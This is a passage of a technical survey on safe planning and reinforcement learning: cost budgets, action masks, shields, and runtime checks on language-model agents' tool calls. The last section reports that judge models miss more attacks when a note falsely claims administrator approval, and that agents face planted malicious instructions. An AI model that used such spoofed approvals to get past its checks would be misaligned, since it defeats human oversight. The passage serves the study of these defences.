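| Avoid, small maps | 70% (181) | 78% (705) | 58% (500) | 59% (2,298) |
| Avoid, large maps | 49% (283) | 76% (1,017) | 73% (584) | 77% (2,634) |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 97% (151) | 96% (574) | 92% (451) | 92% (2,117) |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 86% (278) | 81% (1,042) | 90% (560) | 91% (2,587) |
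| Manhattan | 72% (93) | 75% (387) | 93% (78) | 94% (349) |

More search clearly helped Threshold UCT in the Avoid task, but its score fell slightly on the large SoftAvoid maps. The score penalizes planners that use their whole budget, because if a planner's true average cost equals the budget, its measured average will be slightly over budget about half the time by chance. Threshold UCT passed a looser statistical test, which allowed an overrun of 0.05, in every large SoftAvoid configuration.

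Lee and colleagues' planner did better in Manhattan partly because it refused almost every job, while Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much. A third planner, RAMCP, ignored costs while building its tree and applied the limit only when choosing an action. Even with its longest search, it stayed within budget in only 25% of the Manhattan configurations. A search for reward alone may explore low-cost plans too little to estimate their costs well, so applying the limit at the end relies on poor estimates.

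### Limiting the probability of failure

Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, limit the probability that a run ever fails, instead of its expected cost. Their planner uses an AlphaZero-style network with a third output that estimates this probability. If p is the chance of failing at the current step and p′ the estimated chance of failing later, the search backs up

p + (1 − p)·p′

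with an optional discount on the second term. If the courier has a 5% chance of sliding into the yard now and a 10% chance later, the total is 14.5%.

The search uses the PUCT formula but considers only actions whose estimated failure probability is below an adaptive threshold. The threshold rises when the estimate for the action just explored exceeds it, and falls by a smaller amount otherwise. If the designer's target is 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The planner never applies a threshold below the target, so adaptation can only loosen the limit. It also keeps the threshold high enough that at least one action remains available.

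Moss and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: stopping a robot at the right place despite poor position readings, avoiding an aircraft collision, and storing carbon dioxide underground without leaks. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed.

| | Robot (target 1%) | Aircraft (target 1%) | Carbon storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Fixed threshold | 66% | 3% | 69% |
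| Search without the trained network | 1% | 32% | 100% |
| Trained policy without search | 1% | 0% | 6% |

The planner with the *looser* limit was much safer. Moss and colleagues say this is because a fixed threshold doesn't respond to the outcomes of the planner's actions. Another reason is probably that their program gives every action over the limit a score of zero. If all the actions are over the limit, they tie, and the search no longer uses the failure estimates to favor the safest one. Lee and colleagues' simple pruning planner had a similar problem, as did Younger's planner when no plan passed its check. A planner with a strict limit needs a sensible fallback for when nothing satisfies it.

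The trained policy was almost as safe without search as with it, and the full planner increased reward only modestly. The policy had learned to imitate the constrained search, so the policy prior already reflected much of the cost limit. A 1% failure rate in 100 runs is a single failure, which is too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

### What an average limit allows

A budget of 0.2 lets the courier trespass deliberately on one trip in five. Trespassing is part of the optimal plan, so a better search won't prevent it. When Parthasarathy and colleagues gave an ordinary tree search the best λ in advance, its average cost came close to the limit, but many individual runs exceeded it.

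*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that can enter one of two tunnels and whose expected cost must not exceed 5. The more rewarding tunnel may have rocks that would damage its wheels. In a simplified version, the rover gets a reading that makes the expected cost of this tunnel either 8 or 2, with equal probability. The optimal plan is to enter it in both cases, since the average is 5. After a bad reading, the rover goes ahead at an expected cost of 8, even though a plan within the limit is available. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*.

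Limiting the probability of failure has a different weakness. Once a run has failed, further violations don't change that probability, so the limit gives the agent no reason to avoid them. If the courier has already crossed the first of two yards along its route, the limit won't keep it out of the second.

### Replanning and the remaining budget

The courier makes ten trips a day. If it plans each one with a fresh budget of 0.2, it can average two trespasses a day, with an 89% chance of at least one, even though every plan stays within its own limit. Planners that search again at every step can repeat the error many times within a single trip.

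Suppose the designer instead sets a budget of 0.2 for the whole day and subtracts each trespass when it happens. The robot crosses with probability 20% on the first trip. If it goes around, the budget is still 0.2, so it can cross with the same probability on the second trip, and so on until it crosses. The expected number of trespasses is then 0.89, more than four times the budget. To stay within 0.2, the planner has to subtract the probability of a trespass on each trip, whether or not the robot trespasses. A 20% chance of crossing on the first trip then uses up the whole budget. The robot could also spread the risk by crossing with probability 2% on each trip.

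When a limit applies to an average over possible outcomes, what an agent may do can depend on things that didn't happen, which some researchers find unreasonable. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, discuss an example by Moshe Haviv in which an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. Half the time, chance sends it somewhere it will spend 20% of its time in bad states. The other half, it can choose a rewarding option that would put it in bad states 10% of the time. Taking that option would bring the average to 15%, so the agent has to refuse it, even though 10% is below the limit. Haviv objects that the right choice in a state shouldn't depend on a branch the agent can no longer enter. Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal if the limit drops to 5% once the agent reaches the choice.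 They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and conclude that constraints should apply only to what the agent can control.

Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit at every point the agent can reach. Leaving out discounting, they require

expected cost so far + expected future cost ≤ d

after every possible history of actions and observations. The rover can't enter the tunnel after a bad reading, and the courier can't use a 20% lottery, because after choosing to cross, it would face a cost of 1. It always goes around and gives up 0.02 of value. Under this rule an optimal plan never needs randomness, and replanning doesn't contradict the original plan. Costs can still exceed the limit when the agent is mistaken about the state of the world.

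A stricter rule requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every moment of every run. With a budget of 0.2, the courier could never cross, since one crossing costs 1. With a budget of 2 for the day, it could cross twice and then not again. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that shrinking an ordinary budget can't reliably produce this behavior. In its example, an expected-cost limit has to rule out the risky action entirely. A limit on the probability of exceeding the budget fails at any budget, because once a run has gone over, further costs don't count against the limit.

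To follow the stricter rule, the agent has to track the cost it has accumulated so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this total to the state and penalizes every run that exceeds the limit. Depending on the penalty, this is equivalent to limiting either a chosen percentile of the cost or the average cost of the worst runs.

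*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) replaces the budget with a separate safety value that caps the task value, so extra reward can't raise an action's score above what its safety allows. In theory the resulting policy stays safe at all times, and in tests with neural networks it had almost no violations.

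## Action masks at the first step and throughout the search

A planner with a penalty or a cost budget can still consider crossing the yard, and whether it crosses depends on the estimated rewards and costs. An action mask removes crossing from the available actions before the planner compares them.

### How a mask removes an action

A policy network first gives each action an unrestricted number called a *logit*. The program turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

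P(a) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b))

where l(a) is the action's logit and the sum runs over all the actions. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions whose logits are all 1, so each has a probability of 25%. To mask one of them, the program replaces its logit with minus infinity or, in practice, with a huge negative number such as −100 million. The exponential of that number is effectively zero, and the other three actions rise to 33% each.

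In a tree search, the program must also leave the masked branch out of the tree, because a zero prior alone doesn't always keep PUCT from trying an action. Without a branch, crossing has no visit count or score, so every simulation and the final choice pick the highest total among the remaining actions. The courier therefore goes around however many simulations it runs, and more simulations only improve its choice among the permitted routes. It still goes around if its owner raises the reward for a delivery from 1 to 1,000, even though crossing would then be worth about 100 more than the detour.

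A very small prior gives the same behavior only up to some search budget. With a prior of 0.01%, the courier first tried crossing after about 16 million simulations, but that figure assumed a constant c in the selection formula. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, in which c grows slowly with the number of visits. If MuZero's formula were applied directly to the courier's values, the first try would come after just under a million simulations.

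A mask also resembles an infinite penalty. In *VAM* (2026), a study of action masking in chess, an action outside the mask incurs a fixed penalty and ends the run. A finite penalty only discourages such actions, but as the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives them a probability of zero.

Inside a search, however, a huge penalty can also make the robot avoid a legal route. Suppose the road to the yard gate also leads to a legal side street, and delivering that way is worth 0.55, more than the detour. With λ at a million, a single simulation that enters the yard leaves the road's average value at about −1,000 even after 1,000 simulations, so the robot takes the detour and misses the better legal route. Masking the crossing at the gate prevents this because the search never records the penalty.

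### Masks and penalties during training

Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a simple strategy game where an agent must harvest resources. At each step the agent picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there, but usually only two squares hold a unit it can command. A randomly picked square holds such a unit 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.3% of the time on the largest.

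They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action. The table gives the average return at the end of training, where 40 counts as solving the task. The last column is for agents that trained with the mask and then played without it.

| Map | Squares to choose from | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
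| 10×10 | 100 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 256 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 576 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

With the mask, the agents earned their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. With penalties, they took between 0.4% and 3.4% on the three larger maps. Agents trained with the largest penalty failed even on the smallest map. They earned a first reward early in training, but by the end they avoided invalid choices and had a return of zero.

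The experiment shows that agents learn poorly from penalties when most of the available actions are invalid. It doesn't test a rule that an agent could benefit from breaking, because invalid actions bring no benefit in this game.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found one reason. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then take the action "descend". In the corridor, descending is useless, so each training update makes it less likely. The network uses many of the same parameters for every state, and the updates therefore also make descending less likely at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet. Under some assumptions, its probability there is at most

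e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the total effect of the corridor updates on the staircase.

In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability that an agent without a mask would descend at a staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability was roughly 50% to 100%. The unmasked agent eventually recovered, so the final returns differed much less. For the strongest network, they were 45.6 with the mask and 43.9 without it.

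The same thing could happen with a rule that applies in most but not all places. If the courier is penalized for opening gates all over town, it may also stop opening the one at the customer's house.

### What a masked agent doesn't learn

The mask prevents this suppression by excluding the masked action from training. In Huang and Ontañón's example with four actions, the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the four logits in proportion to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the third action masked, the proportions are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the network learns nothing about the masked action.

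The courier would therefore learn nothing about trespass if it trained with crossing masked. With only two routes, masking one gives the other a probability of 100%, so neither logit ever changes. A network that starts at 50% for each route would still be at 50% after training. If someone then removed the mask, crossing would get 68% of the visits in a search of 100 simulations, compared with 4.5% for the courier that had learned a habit of going around.

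Huang and Ontañón's agents kept some of their ability without the mask, though on the two largest maps they picked an invalid square in most steps. Zabounidis and colleagues got a much worse result. Without the true mask, their strongest masked agent fell from a return of 45.6 to −0.9 in Craftax, and masked agents in a simpler door-opening game fell from about 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference may be because their masks also removed disastrous moves, such as stepping into lava, whereas an invalid choice in Huang and Ontañón's harvesting game just wastes a turn.

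Designers can mask invalid actions and also train the network to avoid them. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) adds a term to the training loss proportional to the total probability the network gives to invalid actions. The paper uses this term for the permanent rules of a factory schedule. It uses a mask alone for machine breakdowns, because they are temporary and leave no lasting rule for the network to learn.

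Zabounidis and colleagues instead trained their network to predict which actions are valid, so that its predictions could later serve as the mask. The training gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behavior most. In Craftax, the agent's return was 43.2 with the predicted mask and 48.8 with the true one.

Their predictor was 99% accurate, which may not be enough for a rule that the agent can gain reward by breaking. If a learned mask has a 1% chance of wrongly permitting each of 100 possible crossings, and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it permits at least one. The courier's search will find that crossing and choose it over the detour. Reward can't outweigh a learned mask, but a larger search can still exploit the mask's errors, as it can with a learned cost.

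### Masking only the first move

AlphaZero masks illegal moves at every state in its search tree, because its program includes the rules of the game. MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules, so it masks only at the root, where the real game supplies the list of legal moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* explains that this is enough because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

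After the first move of a search, MuZero relies on its policy prior to follow the rules of the game. This worked well in Go, where MuZero matched a planner with a perfect simulator even in searches about 100 times longer than those in its training.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's search trees by training a second network to draw the board that each of MuZero's internal states represents. In Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, the trees included stones placed on occupied points and games that continued after someone had won. The share of positions beyond the end of the game grew with the number of simulations.

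These positions did little harm to play, because MuZero's training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result once a game is over. Its predictions stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end, and a larger search still improved play in Go and Gomoku. Play got worse at thousands of simulations in the video games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, but Guei and colleagues suspect that accumulated errors in the learned model were the cause.

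A designer could also train a network to predict the legal moves at every state in the tree. *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes planners that do this. The predicted masks were imperfect, so the planners used a moderate penalty instead of a ban. They applied the penalty when choosing which actions to try in the search but left it out of the value estimates.

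### What root-only masking costs

Board games are an easy case because an illegal move never leads to a real win. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) tested both kinds of masking on tasks where unsafe states can lie on the shortest path. Their simulated robots are uncertain about their position, earn 1,000 points for reaching a goal and lose 1 point per move. In Obstacle the robot must avoid obstacles, in Refuel it must also avoid running out of energy, and in Rocksample it must not collect dangerous rocks.

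The planner is a tree search without a trained network. It estimates the value of new states by simulating random actions, and it ran 40,000 simulations before every step. Sheng and colleagues computed the permitted actions in advance and restricted the search to them either at the root only or at every simulated step. The table gives the average return over ten runs.

| Task | No mask (unsafe states entered per run) | Mask at the root | Mask at every step |
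|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6×6 | 978.9 (1.0) | 929.9 | 968.1 |
| Obstacle, 8×8 | 972.0 (2.0) | 977.1 | 980.1 |
| Obstacle, 9×9 | 974.0 (1.9) | 944.0 | 962.0 |
| Refuel, 6×6 | 861.4 (20.4) | 795.9 | 939.9 |
| Refuel, 9×9 | 741.9 (40.0) | −261.6 | 904.5 |
| Rocksample, 6×6 | 1,001.1 (0.7) | 492.6 | 1,020.9 |

Neither masked planner entered an unsafe state in any task. Root-only masking was therefore enough for safety, but it sometimes made the robot perform much worse. The same pattern appeared in the larger Refuel and Rocksample tasks, for which Sheng and colleagues computed the permitted actions in pieces to save time. On a 12×12 Refuel grid, the return was −248.4 with root-only masking and 933.6 with masking at every step.

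Sheng and colleagues explain that if a planner masks actions only at the first step, it estimates the value of its first action partly from unsafe simulated paths. It may then choose an action that looks good at first but leads to worse results later.

In the courier example, a mask applied only at the root keeps the robot from trespassing, but the robot never delivers the parcel. At the junction, it can take the detour, worth 0.5, or the legal road to the yard gate. Its simulations continue through the gate and across the yard, so the road seems to be worth 0.6. The robot drives to the gate, which becomes the root of a new search. The mask now removes the option of crossing the yard, so the robot has to turn back. When it reaches the junction again, it runs the same search, gets the same result and returns to the gate.

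More simulations don't help, because 0.6 is the correct value of a plan that the robot will not be allowed to finish. If crossing is masked at every step, the robot turns back on every simulated path through the gate. The value of the road is then 0.4, and the robot takes the detour.

A loop like this could explain the return of −261.6 on the 9×9 Refuel grid. A robot that kept moving and refueling without reaching the goal would score about that much. Sheng and colleagues don't report the paths their robots took, so this is a guess.

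MuZero is partly protected against such loops because it learns from real play. If the courier trained with a root-only mask, it would never get through the gate, and its value network would learn to give the gate a low value. A short search that stops at the gate would use that estimate. A longer one might continue into the yard, where the network has no training data and might value the ground like ordinary road. The value network therefore helps most when the search is short.

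Masking at every step took little extra time. On the 9×9 Refuel grid, it cut planning time from 1.19 to 0.81 seconds per step because the search had fewer branches to explore, but on the 9×9 Obstacle grid, planning time rose from 0.13 to 0.32 seconds.

The mask at every step also catches more unsafe actions as the planner runs more simulations. The robots in Obstacle overshoot by one square on 20% of their moves, and the planner removes an action only after a simulation of it has ended somewhere unsafe. If an action is dangerous only when the robot overshoots, there is an 11% chance that ten simulations will miss the danger, and almost no chance that 100 will.

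### What the list has to get right

A mask enforces a mistaken entry as firmly as a correct one. If the courier's map wrongly marks the only road to a customer as private, the robot never delivers there, and more search will not reveal the mistake. The mask also doesn't keep the robot out of places missing from the map, such as the garden next door in the earlier example.

Someone also has to supply the list. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) ask an expert for a rule with a number left blank, such as "move fast if the chance that the path is clear is at least x". A program then chooses the x that agrees with as many of the planner's past decisions as possible. The results stayed good when those decisions included some errors. But if the planner made the same mistake often enough, the fitted rule could permit it,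 unless the expert also set a minimum for x.

In other cases, checking an action takes so long that nobody can prepare the list in advance. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of designing a building, where each change may need long simulations to check. Their agent learns the mask by trying actions. They argue against using penalties for this, because one attempt shows whether an action is allowed, while a penalty mixes that information with noisy rewards.

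In their model, each attempt reveals a score that is positive for valid actions and negative for invalid ones. The score is a weighted sum of d known features, so an agent that avoids every action already shown to be invalid makes at most d invalid attempts. Their basic algorithm treats an action as valid unless the evidence so far rules it out. That is reasonable for a simulated building, but the courier would learn about each new kind of private land by trespassing on it. A cautious designer could instead permit only actions that the evidence has already shown to be valid.

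The list also depends on the state, which the agent may not know. In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, a robot could be in either of two neighboring squares. Moving east is safe from one square but could end at an obstacle from the other, so the mask has to remove that move. The planner tracks the robot's possible positions with 10,000 samples. A position with a one-in-10,000 probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in the samples, in which case the mask ignores it. Sheng and colleagues warn that their guarantee depends on having enough samples.

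A mask that lists actions by name may not account for how an action's effect depends on where the robot takes it. So far "cross the yard" has been a single action, but a real robot has actions such as "drive one meter north", which is harmless on most streets but is trespassing at the gate. Sheng and colleagues' mask avoids this problem by checking which states an action could lead to. A planner may still find permitted actions that do the same harm in another way.

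A mask that checks only the next step can let the robot enter a dead end. In the earlier example of the one-way lane, the robot can get out only by trespassing, so masking trespass leaves it no allowed action. If the program masks actions by setting their logits to −100 million, every action then has the same logit, so the softmax gives them all the same probability and the robot picks a forbidden action at random.

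Applying the same one-step list throughout the search may not solve this, because the robot earns its reward before it gets stuck, so the lane can still look like a good route. The list has to exclude the lane by permitting only actions that keep the robot in the winning region, where it can stay safe from then on. Sheng and colleagues computed their permitted actions this way, and the absence of unsafe states in their results depends on it.

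Looking far enough ahead is harder when people are moving around the robot. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) built masks from predictions of where pedestrians would walk, with a margin for error based on how wrong recent predictions had been. The predictions covered only three steps, and the search applied no mask beyond that. The robot was meant to keep a safe distance at least 95% of the time. In tests with recorded movements of 35 to 200 pedestrians, it did so 95.1% to 98.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% to 94.4% without a mask.

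## Shields that check actions before execution

A mask that checks only the next step lets the courier robot enter a lane it can't leave without trespassing. To keep the robot out, a program has to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable, however many steps away. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute such a check from a written rule and a rough model of the agent's surroundings. This check, called a shield, works without information about how the agent chooses its actions.

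### Computing a shield on a small grid

Suppose the courier drives around nine squares, moving one square north, south, east or west at each step. It can't stand still.

| 1: road | 2: road | 3: road |
|---|---|---|
| 4: road | 5: road | 6: icy slope |
| 7: one-way lane, east only | 8: one-way lane, east only | 9: yard |

A robot that drives onto the icy slope may slide south into the yard before it can stop. If it doesn't slide, it can drive on as usual. The method has five steps:

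1. The designer writes a *safety specification*, a statement that something bad never happens. Here it is "the robot never enters square 9". Alshiekh and colleagues write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", so a rule can also cover order and timing.
2. The designer supplies an *abstraction*, a simplified model that lists the possible outcomes of each action. It can leave out rewards and probabilities, but it has to include everything that might really happen. For the courier, driving onto square 6 has two possible outcomes, square 6 and square 9.
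3. A program combines the specification and the abstraction into a game. The agent picks actions, and an imaginary opponent picks among their possible outcomes. The agent wins if it never breaks the specification.
4. The program finds the winning region by elimination. It begins with squares 1 to 8 and keeps removing any square where every available action might lead outside the remaining set. Square 8 goes first, because its only exit is the yard. Square 7 follows, because its only exit is square 8. Every other square offers a way to stay in the set, so the winning region is squares 1 to 6.
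5. In each of these squares, the shield permits the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region.

The courier's shield blocks moves into the lane from squares 4 and 5, onto the ice from squares 3 and 5, and into the yard from square 6. It permits every other move. Square 6 belongs to the winning region because a robot that starts there can drive away north or west, but the shield never lets the robot drive onto it. The shield would be the same for any nonzero probability of sliding, even one in a million.

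Rules about timing need more states. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-liter tank that must never run dry or overflow, with a valve that has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The game therefore tracks both the water level and the time since the valve last moved, and has 602 states. The resulting shield won't let the agent open the valve above 93 liters, because up to six liters could flow in before the valve may close again.

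Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield blocks an action only if, in some world consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *preemptive* shield is an action mask, since it gives the agent the list of permitted actions before the agent chooses. A *post-posed* shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it only if it isn't permitted. The agent needs no information about a post-posed shield, so a designer can add one to a finished system.

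The action that a shield substitutes may be safe but useless. If the courier on square 4 tries to enter the lane, the shield can send it north or east, and perhaps only one of those moves leads toward the customer. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked one it permits. A planner that searches without the list can still get stuck in a loop at the yard gate, as it can when a mask applies only at the root.

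The original experiments used agents that learn by trial and error, without search. In two small grid worlds, only the agents without a shield broke the rules. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, partly because each correction let them update their estimates for at least two actions. A simulated car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one. In the video game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out without changing the agent's score. For the grids, the car and the water tank, computing the shield took two seconds or less.

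### What the guarantee covers

The agent never breaks the specification if it starts in the winning region, the abstraction includes everything that can happen, and every action passes through the shield. This holds because every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, and every possible outcome of a permitted action is also in the winning region, so the agent can never leave it.

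The proof doesn't depend on how the agent picks among the permitted actions or on how large the rewards are. It holds for an agent that acts at random and for one that compares a billion plans.

The shield's guarantee depends on its model. If the abstraction leaves out the ice and a customer lives on square 6, the shield lets the robot drive there. If the robot slides on 10% of its trips, the chance of at least one trespass in ten deliveries is 65%. A bigger search won't help if the planner's model also leaves out the ice. Even if the planner's model includes the ice, the planner may still choose the trip if its score counts only deliveries.

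The original construction also stops protecting the robot once the abstraction proves wrong. When something happens that the abstraction rules out, the agent wins the game, because the shield only has to work in worlds that match the abstraction. The shield then permits every action, so a robot that had slid into the yard could go on trespassing. A designer who wants a safer response, such as stopping, has to add it separately. A mistake in the specification is harder to notice, because the robot can do the wrong thing without contradicting the abstraction.

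### Shields that accept some risk

If every street is a little icy, no action is free of risk and the winning region is empty. Probabilistic shields therefore work with probabilities instead of worst cases. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual design, which judges one action at a time. This design computes the lowest risk the agent could achieve after taking the action, and blocks the action if that risk is too far above the lowest available in the current state.

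This calculation assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on, which it may not be. Suppose the courier's shield permits any move that adds at most one percentage point of risk. If the robot takes the full one-point risk at every junction, its chance of trespassing is 9.6% after ten junctions and 63% after a hundred. A planner that maximizes speed will take every permitted risk that saves time, so a better search can increase the total risk.

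Heck and colleagues give an example in which the agent faces one unavoidable 10% risk and two optional ones. With a total limit of 20%, the agent can take only one of the optional risks, since 1 − 0.9² is 19%. Taking both brings the total to 27%. The shield therefore has to track whether the agent took the first optional risk in order to decide whether to allow the second.

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield, even one with a perfect memory of the agent's path, can both enforce the limit and permit every plan that respects it. Suppose a coin toss sends the courier to a northern or a southern depot. From either one it can cross the yard or take a safe road, and the limit is a 50% chance of trespassing. Crossing only from the northern depot respects the limit, and so does crossing only from the southern one. At one depot,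 the shield can't observe what the courier would have done at the other, so to permit both plans it has to permit crossing at both depots. A courier that uses both permissions trespasses every time.

Heck and colleagues solve this by permitting only some of the acceptable plans. Their shield starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through a record of what the agent has tried. It adds an action if even the riskiest plan it would then permit stays within the limit. The order of the record matters because the shield permits crossing at whichever depot comes first. The shield can keep learning while the agent is in use, but it must update only between runs. If it updated during a run, it would permit crossing at whichever depot the robot had reached, and the robot would again trespass every time.

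The table shows the probability of failure for agents trained only for reward, with the share of actions the shield permitted in parentheses.

| Task (limit) | No shield | Safest actions only | Limit on each step | Learned between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management (5%) | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (about 100%) | 4.7% (84%) |
| Drone delivery, small map (20%) | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (about 100%) | 16.0% (54%) |
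| Drone delivery, large map (20%) | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 19.7% (73%) |

The step-by-step shield had no effect on two of the tasks. It happened to do well on the third, but its design doesn't guarantee that. The shield that learned between runs kept within the limit each time and allowed more actions than the most cautious shield. Its guarantee holds only if the model is complete and its probabilities are correct.

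### Worlds too large or changeable to solve in advance

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that can move, so solving the whole game in advance soon becomes impractical. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, do the calculation while the agent runs. As the robot drives toward a junction, the shield estimates how likely each action there is to cause a collision within the next k steps, accounting for every way the other vehicles might have moved by then. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the actions that are much riskier than the safest one, so at least one action always remains.

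The shield checks only k steps ahead. With k set to 5, it would let the courier robot enter a lane that forces a trespass ten steps later. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a k larger than the number of steps between neighboring junctions. The calculation may also take longer than the drive to the next junction, so the robot needs a safe way to wait.

In tests of online shields on a two-player version of the game Snake, agents with a shield always did better during training. But when the shield was removed afterwards, they usually behaved less safely than agents that had trained without one.

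*Dynamic* shields learn the safety model while the agent trains. They suit unmapped environments, but they can't block a danger that the model doesn't yet contain.

Robots that choose speeds and steering angles use similar filters. A *safety layer* replaces the proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the constraint. A *barrier function* measures the margin to danger and limits how fast that margin may shrink. If a robot 10 meters from a fence may close at most 20% of the remaining distance at each step, it can move 2 meters closer, then 1.6, and it never reaches the fence. In the version Könighofer and colleagues describe, a *predictive filter* carries out an action only if a backup controller could still reach a safe state within k steps afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over. All three methods depend on a model of how the robot moves, so errors in that model weaken them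 just as they weaken a shield.

### What a check on tool calls can enforce

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like send an email, transfer money or cancel a booking. A check between the agent and its tools can serve as a shield. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), the check must decide whether to allow each irreversible call before it runs, and must never interfere with an agent that is following the rule. Ray proves that such a check can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment and the check can recognize that moment from what has happened so far.

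A shield can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient, because it can keep a running total. It can't enforce a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation, because it can't determine whether a confirmation will come when the agent asks to pay. It can't undo the payment later, and blocking the payment would stop agents that were going to confirm.

The proof applies only if the check uses correct facts. Enforcing a rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires a judgment about the text, usually from another language model, which makes mistakes. A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls, and processing its scores differently doesn't remove that trade-off. As with a learned mask, repeated attempts make a violation more likely to get through, whereas an exact check on correct data blocks a forbidden call every time.

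Ray tested 23 models as judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 malicious instructions. To certify a miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block everything, largely because each calibration used only 17 or 18 malicious examples, too few to certify 5% at any looser setting. With a target of 10%, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. Adding a short note that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested this way.

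### How current systems check calls

The simplest checks are ordinary code. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) adds four checks to an airline benchmark whose tools otherwise carry out any well-formed request, including ones that airline policy forbids. The checks read the booking database before each change. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, and another blocks changes to the number of passengers. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try something else.

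*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original shield. A language model translates a company manual into temporal logic, and a program solves a game between the agent and the possible results of its calls. The solution marks which calls are unsafe and which bring the task closer to completion. If an agent tries to book a trip before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. With open models, it can also set the probabilities of the relevant tokens to zero so that the agent cannot write an unsafe call.

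In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) try each call an agent makes on a copy of a simulated world before letting it take effect. Their check remembers earlier calls, so it can catch a series of calls that look harmless individually but add up to a violation. In one set of nine attacks and nine harmless runs, it stopped every attack and refused no calls in the harmless runs. A simpler check that looked at each call alone missed two thirds of the attacks and interfered with a third of the harmless runs.

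| Check | Agent and task | Violations, without and with | Task success, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact code (Reddy and colleagues) | gpt-4o-mini, airline service | – | 29.6%, 42.0% |
| Exact code (Reddy and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, airline service | – | 61.2%, 71.6% |
| Game with advice (Anand and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 mini, airline service | – | 34%, 61% (all five attempts) |
| Strict model judge (Ray) | Small language model, tasks with planted attacks | 4.7%, 0.4% | 25.4%, 18.0% |
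| Simulated world (Kekatos and colleagues) | Scripted planner, medical evacuation | 77%, 0% | 100%, 85% |

The airline results show that blocking actions can raise task success. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, forbidden calls often made the task fail, and 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. The improvement was concentrated in tasks where a check blocked an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. A second round with three times as many runs gave almost the same overall gain, but the GPT-5.2 result comes from a single round. The checks added little in a retail benchmark whose tools already enforce their own rules.

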